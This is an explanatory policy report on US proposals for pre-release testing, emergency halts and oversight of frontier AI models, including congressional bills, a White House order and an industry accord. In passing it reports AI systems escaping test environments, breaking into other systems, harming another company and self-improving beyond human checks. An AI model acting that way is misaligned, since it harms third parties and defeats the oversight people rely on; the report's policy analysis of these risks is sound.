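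The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, by requiring the developer to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight" in AI development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, possibly faster than people can check them.

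A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. An evaluator can count the processors before training begins. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, so a company could break a capability limit by accident. But an input limit doesn't account for better algorithms. If CAISI allowed a developer to triple its computing power in a year, and better algorithms made each operation three times as productive over the same period, the developer's effective computing power would grow ninefold.

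Finally, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position would then have a clearer claim for damages. This should work fairly well for losses a developer can afford. It would not fully cover the $10 trillion disaster, because no lawsuit can recover more than the developer is able to pay.

### Emergency halts and the 18-month wait

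Most of the SAFE draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after the president signed the bill. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development. The delay would allow time to write the standards and hire the evaluators. But Congress could start some duties much earlier, such as reporting serious incidents, which doesn't require a finished federal standard.

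The commerce secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately and would provide nearly all of the law's protection for the first year and a half. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

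Emergency halts have wider support than the rest of the bill. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has also said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act also provides for emergency orders.

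The usefulness of this power depends on what counts as an emergency. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

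Imminence is hard to establish by testing. A test may show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but not that a novice is about to try. If officials read the imminence condition strictly, they would have to wait until they learned of a plot, and by then the model might be on thousands of computers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

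The same difficulty could arise if the SAFE AI Act adopted Jacobs's word "immediate" as its legal test. The difficulty would matter less once the draft's other provisions took effect, because the secretary would then not need to declare an emergency to block a model that failed its review.

### Approval before release

Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, describing it as "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system under which developers could not release advanced models without approval. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and independent verification organizations would carry them out. In September, Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" within AI companies and a law requiring all companies to accept them.

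Requiring approval differs from a power to block mainly in what happens when the government does nothing. A model that the office is too busy to review can be released if officials only have the power to block it, but stays off the market if the developer needs approval. The burden of a slow or underfunded regulator therefore falls on the public under a power to block, and on the developer and its customers under an approval requirement.

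Requiring approval also shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that a model is safe enough. Without that requirement, officials need evidence that a model is dangerous before they can block it. The shift makes sense where the developer knows far more about the model than the government does, but the burden is heavy if nobody has agreed on what counts as evidence of safety. Whether today's tests can support approval decisions is disputed.

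Cantwell's October framework would also hold back a model until an independent audit confirmed that it met NIST's standards. Those standards would cover weapons and cyberattacks, the loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape from secure test environments. Systems able to improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls would face a heightened review. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, government and independent experts would test models continually.

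The framework calls for separate, specialized standards for open-source models. This is reasonable, because a developer that publishes a model's weights can't later add safeguards to the copies other people hold. The standards would therefore have to rely more on what the model can do than on how the developer promises to supervise it.

At the hearing after the Hugging Face attack, Cantwell argued that federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models. She named the national laboratories and specialists in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security. Ramzanali agreed, noting that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. A private auditor would find it hard to match the government's experts on nuclear weapons, where most of the relevant knowledge is classified, but would have less trouble on software security.

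The proposals divide the work quite differently:

| Proposal | Who tests | Against what standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review-office bill (S. 5616, 2024; lapsed) | The developer, with a test designed by the office, which reviews the results | Federal rubrics for weapons and cyber risks | The under secretary for AI safety, with an appeal to the commerce secretary |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938, 2025) | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | No passing mark; the tests estimate the likelihood of adverse incidents | Nobody, on the basis of results; a developer that does not take part may not release |
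| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, December 2026) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards set by the government | The commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations set up by a new Commerce regulator | The government, by withholding approval |
| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | Government and independent experts | Enforceable NIST standards | Release waits until an independent audit confirms compliance |

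### The objection that review takes too long

A model that waits three months for a federal decision may be out of date by the time it is released. During the delay, the developer loses sales and the public goes without the model's benefits, which could include finding security flaws before attackers do.

The 2024 bill is the clearest about how long a review could take, because it sets deadlines. A model that passed would wait up to 90 days for the review and up to five more for the notice. A developer that failed two reviews and then lost its appeal could spend 280 days on the process, not counting the time it needed to prepare its requests. By then it would probably have a newer model to submit. The bill would, however, put repeat reviews ahead of others in the queue.

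Whether an office could keep to 90 days depends on how many models it had to examine. If five developers each released four models a year, and each review took the full 90 days, the office would have about five reviews open at any time, which seems manageable if it is well staffed. But developers also update their models between major releases, and S. 5616 counts companies as developers if they fine-tune a covered model (train it further for a particular purpose). If each update needed a review, the office could face hundreds of reviews a year.

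The bill lets the under secretary choose which notices to review, so a regulator could let a small update through without review and spend its time on a model with a large jump in ability. An approval system would need a similar exemption for minor changes, and a rule for what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Treating a missed deadline as approval would protect developers, but it would also give them a reason to file when the regulator was busiest.

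S. 2938 does much worse on delay because it sets no deadline for finishing a test. The embedded evaluators in the SAFE draft could help, since they would already know a model by the time its developer wanted to release it. A review that began during training might delay release by only a few weeks.

### The objection that politicians would misuse the power

An administration could use a blocking power against a company that had offended it, or spare one that had supported it. In 2026 two CAISI directors left within months, and White House officials took a growing part in its work. A secretary who could block a product worth billions of dollars would face much stronger temptations than the head of an office that can only advise.

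S. 5616 has several protections against this. The office could consider only weapons and cyber risks, so it could not block a chatbot for its politics. It would have to judge results by rubrics that Congress had received, explain each prohibition to the developer, and give Congress yearly statistics on reviews and outcomes. The sponsors stressed the bill's narrow scope. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Sen. Maggie Hassan's office, states that the bill "deals exclusively" with these extreme risks.

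The appeal is less reassuring because it goes to the commerce secretary, the under secretary's boss, so it would be of little use to a company the administration disliked. The bill does not provide for court review. A company could probably still sue under general administrative law, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and some of the evidence would be classified.

S. 2938 gives officials less scope to punish a company over a test result, because no result can stop a release. The danger is that the department can demand weights, code and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and the bill has no section on how the department must protect them. Changing the definition of which models are covered requires an act of Congress, so the administration cannot make that political decision itself.

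The SAFE draft's sponsors promise "due process", and Maloy said the bill would give companies "clear rules". Standards written in advance help because a company can show that it met them. But a secretary who may block any model that seems unacceptably dangerous has more discretion. The final text will need to tie that judgment to the standards to make the promise meaningful.

Favoritism toward a company is harder to catch than hostility, because a company that gets an easy review won't complain. The draft's treatment of the states helps with this problem. Jacobs calls the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", and Hashim and colleagues report that neither MONITOR nor the revised FRONTIER Act would displace stronger state laws. California could still enforce its own rules if a federal official went easy on a developer, though no state could help a developer that the federal government had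 unfairly blocked.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current, officially voluntary approach to reviewing models. If they are right, officials already have some influence over releases, without statutory deadlines or any duty to give reasons. Compared with that arrangement, a law with the 2024 bill's protections would limit political misuse in some respects, even though it would also give the government formal power to block a model.

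## Testing led by the White House and the security agencies

The Trump administration has built a system for reviewing frontier models without asking Congress for a law. The system is based on an executive order from June 2026, a framework that the White House decided not to publish, and an agreement with six companies. The White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, make most of the decisions. NIST advises on some of them, and CAISI does not appear in the June order.

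### Section 3 of the June order

President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a way of reviewing models before release.

They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns that determination to the NSA's director, who must consult White House officials and the cybersecurity agency. It is slightly unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model exceeds it, but in practice the NSA will probably do both.

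The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold. The government would have to identify it another way, such as through CAISI's testing agreements.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer with a model in training could ask the government whether the model is likely to be covered. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. For instance, a bank or a power company could find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers had an equally good model.

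The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as time before public release. The government might therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. Defense One reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21 because he disliked that version, and told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026).

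The order sets no passing mark and does not specify what happens if officials object to what they find. The early access seems designed mainly to give defenders a head start. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, on both the benchmark and the framework. But NIST is not among the bodies that the NSA's director must consult about which models are covered.

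That is a pity, because a threshold raises the kind of problem that NIST knows best. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benchmark has 200 hacking tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least half. A model that would complete 48% of all such tasks will still reach 100 in about three tests out of ten, because it happens to get easier tasks. One that would complete 52% will fall short in about one test out of four. A good procedure would give extra tests to models near the threshold. The NSA may well do this, but nobody outside can check because the benchmark is classified.

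### The framework that companies saw and the public did not

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Many people expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework itself. The official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

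The next day, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to it. Campus Technology reported in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the White House announced no agreement after the meeting. Both may be right, since a company can accept voluntary terms without signing anything.

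Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge. NIST and CAISI have no known role in it beyond the consultation the order requires.

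Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to what customers will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious fault. By then, the developer's own staff may also have been using the model for months. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, in secure facilities that log every use. This would reduce the danger from internal use, but only for those few weeks.

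The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. This is a large gap, because many of the models that most worry US officials are open-weight releases from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Including open-weight models might have changed little, though, because those companies would be very unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. CAISI can test their models after release, but that doesn't give defenders a head start.

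American developers of open-weight models worry instead that customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, which developers can't earn if they can't enter the review. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, but the White House official spoke of engaging with "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

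People who disagree about regulation quickly demanded that the framework be published. ARI, which wants stricter rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared a system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

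### The September accord

President Trump signed two documents on September 29. One was the executive order on the term "super intelligence", whose only known effect on CAISI was to rename it.

The other document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, matters more for testing. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. (December reports list Elon Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI.) Microsoft, which attended the August meeting and has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

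The accord is two pages long. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
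2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of the above and makes sure the company acts on them.

The attention to models that break into other systems is unsurprising, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents by then. The accord also covers more dangers than the June order.

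Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But a financial auditor checks the accounts against standards that somebody else wrote, and the accord has no equivalent. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, work that S. 3952 would have NIST help with. The four layers do not include NIST or CAISI.

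The external auditor reports to the company's board committee, but under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the auditor would send its report to a federal official and the developer at the same time. The accord creates no legal duties, although it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

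### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate its policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority.

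It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That began a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force starts work*, reports three pieces of work:

- The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".
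- Michael will build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Clayton and Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.

The reporting system could be the most useful of these for measurement. Laboratory tests are used to predict how a model will behave, and incident reports help show whether those predictions were right. CAISI would be a natural recipient of the reports because it could use them to improve its tests. However, neither CAISI nor NIST has a known role in the Force, though their officials may contribute informally or after moving to the White House.

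The Force's leaders have told companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but did not explain how they would respond to either. Participants in the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He would know the idea from finance, since he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. But it works because federal law requires most brokers to join and the SEC supervises it. Without a statute requiring membership, an AI company could leave a similar body.

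### Auditors by December 31

The accord originally had no dates, but the Force and the six companies agreed on some on December 3. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

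The dates are a limited improvement, because anyone can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the commitments remain voluntary.

The steps are also in an odd order, because a company hires its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to check. The company also writes those standards itself. If one company decides to test for hacking ability before every release and another decides to test once a year, both could pass an audit of their controls. Common standards would solve this. NIST could write them, and Kratsios, who attended the December meeting, has already said that the center should focus on standards. However, the December commitments don't appear to give NIST that job.

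### The administration's case

The administration can fairly claim to have moved quickly. Its agencies had a framework 60 days after the June order, while H.R. 9363 would give CAISI's director 180 days after enactment just to define which systems are covered. Officials can also revise a framework in a few weeks if a new model has an unexpected ability, while Congress might need years to amend a statute.

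Officials argue that cooperation works better than regulation. The June order promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made a similar case when the accord was unveiled. Some evidence supports this argument. In July, Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and all six signatories accepted dates in December that no law required.

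There is also a reasonable argument for secrecy, although the administration has done little to explain it. A published benchmark would let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. It might also show foreign intelligence services which hacking techniques the NSA considers most dangerous.

These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the threshold, but they are much weaker for the rest of the framework. An enemy would gain very little from knowing who chooses the trusted partners or how a developer can dispute a decision. Even keeping the threshold secret has a drawback, because a developer may need staff with security clearances to take part in the classified evaluations, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise their law firm's clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. A large company can arrange that more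 easily than a startup with 40 employees.

### No penalties, and no permanence

The order contains no penalty for developers that stay out and provides no new funding. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

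Levi and colleagues expect that a company that refuses to take part could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. That gives companies with large federal sales a good reason to cooperate. A developer that sells nothing to the government has almost no such reason, though it could be just as dangerous.

The next president could revoke the June order on the first day in office, as President Trump did on January 20, 2025, with the broad AI safety order that President Biden had signed on October 30, 2023. A president can also change course without revoking the order, for instance by raising the secret threshold until no model is covered, and the public might never find out.

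The AI Safety Institute survived the 2025 change of president under a new name, and Levi and colleagues see the June framework as continuing the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. A future administration might therefore keep the reviews because it finds them useful. But developers can't count on that, and neither can an agency deciding whether to spend several years building a secure test facility.

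### Whether review has become approval

Thierer called the August framework a "de facto licensing regime", and Hashim and colleagues' comparison of current practice with the MONITOR Act implies much the same.

The June order rules out using section 3 to create a licensing requirement. It makes early access voluntary and caps it at 30 days, and it gives no official the power to extend that period or refuse a release.

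But the no-licensing clause applies only to section 3. The order's general provisions preserve agencies' authority under other laws, including export control laws. In June, the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which "effectively took" them off the market, according to Forlini. It then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available. Export controls formally restrict what foreigners can receive, but a company that can't verify every user's nationality may have to withdraw a model from everyone.

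The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. If officials used export controls to hold back a model that had failed the voluntary review, its developer could challenge the controls under other laws but could not sue to enforce the order's promise.

The other known cases are weaker evidence of an approval system. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6 and saw Google's model early, but neither case shows that officials would have stopped a release. Early access could also have been part of an ordinary consultation.

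The arrangement as a whole leaves out open-weight models and lets any developer decline, so "licensing" is too strong a word for it. But "voluntary" probably understates the pressure on large developers of closed models. They have seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so releasing a model over officials' objections would be a considerable risk, and none is known to have tried it.

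## The case against a federal testing body, or against relying on one

Free-market critics like Adam Thierer expect a federal testing body to end up controlling the industry. They were warning about federal AI oversight well before the White House began reviewing models. Independent Senator Bernie Sanders and some safety and consumer groups worry instead that testing will let companies carry on as before while Congress feels it has acted.

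### Cruz's fight against the institute in 2024

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the opposition when the Senate Commerce Committee took up the Future of AI Innovation Act on July 31, 2024. His opening statement, in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, described "regulatory capture" in which well-connected AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their own products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He argued that the rules protect those companies from smaller competitors and drive innovation to China. Cruz wanted "incremental and targeted" laws instead, such as one against fake explicit images of real people.

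Senator Cruz tried and failed to remove the section of the bill that would have established the AI Safety Institute, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Communications Daily (2024) reported that an amendment to rescind President Biden's AI order lost 14–12 along party lines. Yet no other senator backed Cruz's attempt to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on that order and anything like it, according to Axios (2024). If both accounts are right, the committee's Republicans disliked Biden's order much more than the institute.

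A few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, still kept the bill out of must-pass legislation that winter. Senator Young told Axios that he was "happy to call it something else" and that nobody had ever offered a substantive objection. He changed the name, but Cruz objected to the standards themselves. At a hearing in spring 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order, Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation" and guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

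A later event weakened part of Cruz's case. He told the committee in 2024 that the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that nobody had seen such damage from AI. The attack on Hugging Face two years later was far from existential, but it showed that a model could break out of a test environment and harm another company.

The argument that industry would capture the institute has stronger support. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the 2024 bill. Supporters can reply that companies have innocent reasons to want a common test, and that some of the bill's backers wanted stricter rules than the companies did. In 2024, ITI, a technology trade group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a critic of the industry, jointly urged Congress to write the institute into law or risk "letting other countries write the rules". Support from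 an industry critic makes it less likely that the proposal simply serves the companies, but it doesn't rule out capture.

### When voluntary guidance hardens

The R Street Institute's *Welcome to the Techlash* argued that the 2024 bill, though written to create standards and tools, would in practice codify what the Biden administration was already doing. It quoted Thierer, who did not object to agencies using NIST's voluntary guide to AI risk but feared that they would gradually turn it into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime".

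A voluntary test could become mandatory in practice without anyone intending it. Suppose NIST recommends that developers run a certain test before every release. A federal agency copies the recommendation into its contracts, and a regulator cites it as good practice. Then someone sues a developer that skipped the test, arguing that ignoring NIST's advice was negligent. By that point most developers would feel they had to run the test, although Congress never voted to require it.

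Supporters mostly accept the prediction. Obernolte hopes that regulators will use the center's evaluations, and Divyansh Kaushik expected best practices to become standards and then regulation. Supporters and critics disagree over whether the public would have enough control over this process. The best reply to the critics is that a regulator usually has to propose a binding rule, take comments and defend the rule in court, so companies could object. This answers the worry about regulations fairly well, but it is a weaker answer for contracts and lawsuits, where guidance can gain force with much less debate.

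### Delay, paperwork and rivals

After the center announced its May 2026 testing agreements, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, would accept reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks" but not "a bloated bureaucracy" (both quoted in Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

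Castro's warning depends on the government being able to delay a release. The center can't do that under its voluntary agreements, and the June order caps early access at 30 days, which is roughly within Krishna's limit. The warning applies much better to a compulsory review, such as the one in the 2024 review-office bill, which could take 90 days.

Brookings, another think tank, replies that rushing out untrustworthy models is "a way to scare away individual and institutional customers". This is true of a model that gives a hospital wrong answers, but less so of one that helps a stranger make a pathogen, because the developer's customers may be happy with it. Carvao makes a better argument for testing, which is that the public gains nothing when somebody discovers a dangerous hacking ability only after launch. Carvao also says the center reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered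 vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. But Carvao shares some of the critics' fears, and warns that a review without clear limits, deadlines and appeals can "drift into a licensing regime".

A related complaint is that only large companies can afford compliance. Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony at a House Judiciary hearing. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If an audit costs $3 million (an invented figure), that is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion, but 5% for one that takes in $60 million.

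Lawmakers can fix much of this with thresholds. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the smaller company would need an audit only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI, and $3 million is at most 0.3% of that. Thresholds wouldn't help with trade secrets, though. Roll Call reported that the trade group NetChoice generally supported the June draft but feared its data-sharing requirements would put entrepreneurs' private records at risk.

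Thresholds also do little for open-source developers. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reports critics' warnings that the safety push is designed to sideline American companies that favor open-source models. Whatever the motive, no publisher of open weights, large or small, can follow a rule that requires it to monitor its model after release. The separate standards proposed in Senator Cantwell's framework are probably the best available answer, but nobody has written them yet.

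### Influence over speech and over results

Cruz won some amendments in 2024, including one that, according to Transformer, would have had the president prohibit agency guidance telling developers to design AI "in an equitable way". The fear behind it is that testing a model for bias requires deciding what an unbiased answer looks like. If the government does the testing, officials gain some influence over what a model tells millions of people.

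The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan addressed the problem by ordering a study of how federal agencies' dealings with AI platforms might affect protected speech. Confining the testing body to weapons and cyber risks, as the 2024 review-office bill did, would be a firmer protection. Such limits need to be in a statute, because an administration can easily widen an office's instructions. The AI Action Plan, for example, already has the center look for Chinese government influence in foreign models, which may well involve judging their answers about politics.

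McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*, was more worried about the effect of testing on NIST itself. If NIST evaluated particular models, companies and campaigners would have good reason to lobby over the results, and people might then stop trusting its other measurements. McBride pointed to reports that NIST staff had threatened in March 2024 to resign over the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to a senior post at the institute. Those reports relied on anonymous sources, but the center's troubles in 2026 make the general concern look reasonable. McBride didn't want to abolish the institute and thought NIST was probably a good place for it.

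The strongest reply to fears about official influence is that officials already have it. Fortune (2026) reports that five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Adam Schiff, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach" to frontier models, citing the June export controls. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Hawley said he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but would like "to put a little more process around it". Trahan similarly wanted the work done in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it. These arguments are persuasive against critics who object to secret or arbitrary pressure, but not against those who think the government should have no role.

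### Why some critics want limits first

On September 3, 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, which they unveiled on September 23. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders complained that AI companies admit they don't fully understand their technology. The announcement also argues that none of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise to halt or delay work if a model became too dangerous.

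Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would immediately stop development of the most advanced AI systems. Development could resume only after a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and an individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

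The case for setting limits first is strongest if a mistake would be irreversible. As a hypothetical example, suppose that developers finish 20 frontier models a year, that 1 in 100 could cause a catastrophe, and that a test catches 90% of those. Each model then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous and passing the test. Over ten years, or 200 models, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is about 18%. Somebody could therefore think highly of a test and still not want to rely on it.

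Supporters of an institute can reply that the Sanders-Casar bill needs one too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, this might cover models already on sale, and somebody would have to test a model to find out whether it qualified. The department would also monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. Once the temporary pause ended, the country would again depend on reviewers who might miss something, although the permanent ban would still prohibit the most capable systems.

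A pause needs less measurement than a safety standard because it can be based on a limit on computing power. Under a pause, uncertainty about a model's safety is also a reason not to release it.

The Future of Life Institute's recommendations would make uncertainty count against a system's release without imposing a general pause. Developers would have to prove that a system is suitable for release, and independent auditors could prohibit the release if they found a significant unresolved risk.

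The usual objection to a pause is that China would keep developing AI. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But that treaty, signed in 1987, relied on inspectors who could verify that each side was destroying its missiles. A comparable agreement on AI would need people who can check what the other country is building, which is a reason to develop measurement alongside any ban.

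### Testing as cover for weak rules

Several groups that want strong regulation opposed the June draft, even though it would have written the center into law. Brad Carson of ARI told Roll Call that the draft's freeze on state laws would turn a floor "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

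*Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition letter from Demand Progress, granted that the draft would strengthen federal standards-setting and that this was worth doing, but argued that Congress could do so on the merits at any time. The copy published by Check My Ads adds that a state attorney general with a limited budget will hesitate to spend years in court against very rich companies. Preemption could therefore discourage states from enforcing even laws that a court would have upheld.

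Others doubted that the federal side of the bargain would be effective. Ben Winters called it a "weak and convoluted regulatory state" in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026). J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the Washington Examiner that the measures would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce them.

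These objections are mostly to provisions that Congress might attach to a testing body but could leave out. LawAI, the institute where Charlie Bullock works, thought Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but considered it the best federal design so far. It thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

The worry that a testing body would weaken the demand for limits, even if Congress passed it alone, is harder to answer. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner argued against licensing partly because NIST already has voluntary guidelines and a center with voluntary commitments from developers. The critics expect opponents of regulation to use the center in this way. But some supporters of testing kept pushing for limits. ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI and Cantwell all backed the voluntary Senate bill in February 2026 and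 were calling for binding rules by October.

### Where the Senate talks stalled

The talks between Cruz, Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Majority Leader John Thune brought both kinds of opposition together. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that sources saw their bill as the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Two years earlier, he had called such dangers theoretical.

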